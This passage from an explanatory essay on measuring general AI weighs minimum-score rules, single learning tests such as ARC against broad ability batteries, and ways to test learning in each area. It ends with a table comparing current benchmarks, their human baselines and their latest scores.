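But a minimum rule makes measurement errors more serious. Suppose a system is good enough to pass all ten tests, but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it. It will fail at least one about 40% of the time. Testers would have to use many tasks for each ability, or let a system retake a test with new questions.

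The rule can also require more than most people can do. Few people are above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be. Abilities tend to go together in people, so the real share is higher. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in 11. DeepMind's hypothetical system that beats the median on everything would therefore have a better all-round profile than most people.

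The right floor for AGI is probably well below the median. Testers could set it at the level an adult needs to live and work independently. Even this would be wrong for some abilities, because a blind person may score zero on visual processing, and a deaf person on auditory processing, and still be generally intelligent. A strict minimum makes more sense for learning, memory and reasoning than for particular senses.

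### One hard test or a broad battery?

ARC Prize has concentrated on one core ability, learning unfamiliar things. The best argument for this strategy is that learning is how people acquire most of their other abilities. If a system could learn anything efficiently, its current weaknesses wouldn't matter much, because it could overcome them with practice. A single well-designed test is also easier to keep secret and replace than ten.

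However, the argument works only if learning in the test predicts learning elsewhere, and nobody has shown that Astra would learn a job as quickly as it learned the games. Even if it did, the benefit wouldn't last in a model that forgets what it learned at the end of each session.

A broad battery makes fewer assumptions, because it tests each ability directly. But developers can prepare for each part separately. They could train a model on social puzzles, then on memory exercises, and so on until it passed every test, and it might still struggle with an ability that nobody had thought to include. Hidden questions reduce this problem but don't remove it, as the ARC puzzles showed.

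Testers could combine the two strategies by measuring how well a system learns in each area of ability. For language, they could teach it a small invented language rather than check whether it knows French. For social skills, they could put it in a simulated town with unfamiliar customs and see how quickly it stops offending people, rather than ask it about familiar manners. They would then compare its progress with that of people who had the same lessons, and require at least a modest result in every area. Such a test would be hard to prepare for and would still reveal a missing ability.

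A test of learning that lasts for weeks should probably come first. Most jobs require such learning, GPT-5 completely lacked it according to the one battery that has published scores for it, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it. It should also be possible to build a test of it that ordinary people find easy, which is harder to do for original ideas or scientific research.

| Test | Ability it adds | Human baseline | Latest score | Main weakness |
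|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-4 | Original ideas, perhaps self-improvement | None yet | None yet | No published design |
| ASI-Bench | Research with little guidance | None in the main results | 51.60 with only goal and data, GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Programs written for each project may score higher |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Work by paid professionals | 2.5% at release, October 2025 | Only remote work, and the score predates current models |
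| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | Not listed | 38.2%, Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | Only work with verifiable results |
| METR's time horizons | Longer tasks, mostly in software | Time that skilled people need | About an hour in March 2025, with no reliable figure for the best current models | Too few long tasks |
| Growing game collections | Chance, change and other players | New players of each game | No common score | Mostly clear rules and results |
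| Battery by Hendrycks and colleagues | Lasting memory, language, sight and hearing | A well-educated adult | 57 out of 100, GPT-5, October 2025 | The total can hide a zero |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Social understanding, attention and self-knowledge | Representative sample of adults | Only hypothetical profiles, 2026 | Lacks tests for several abilities |
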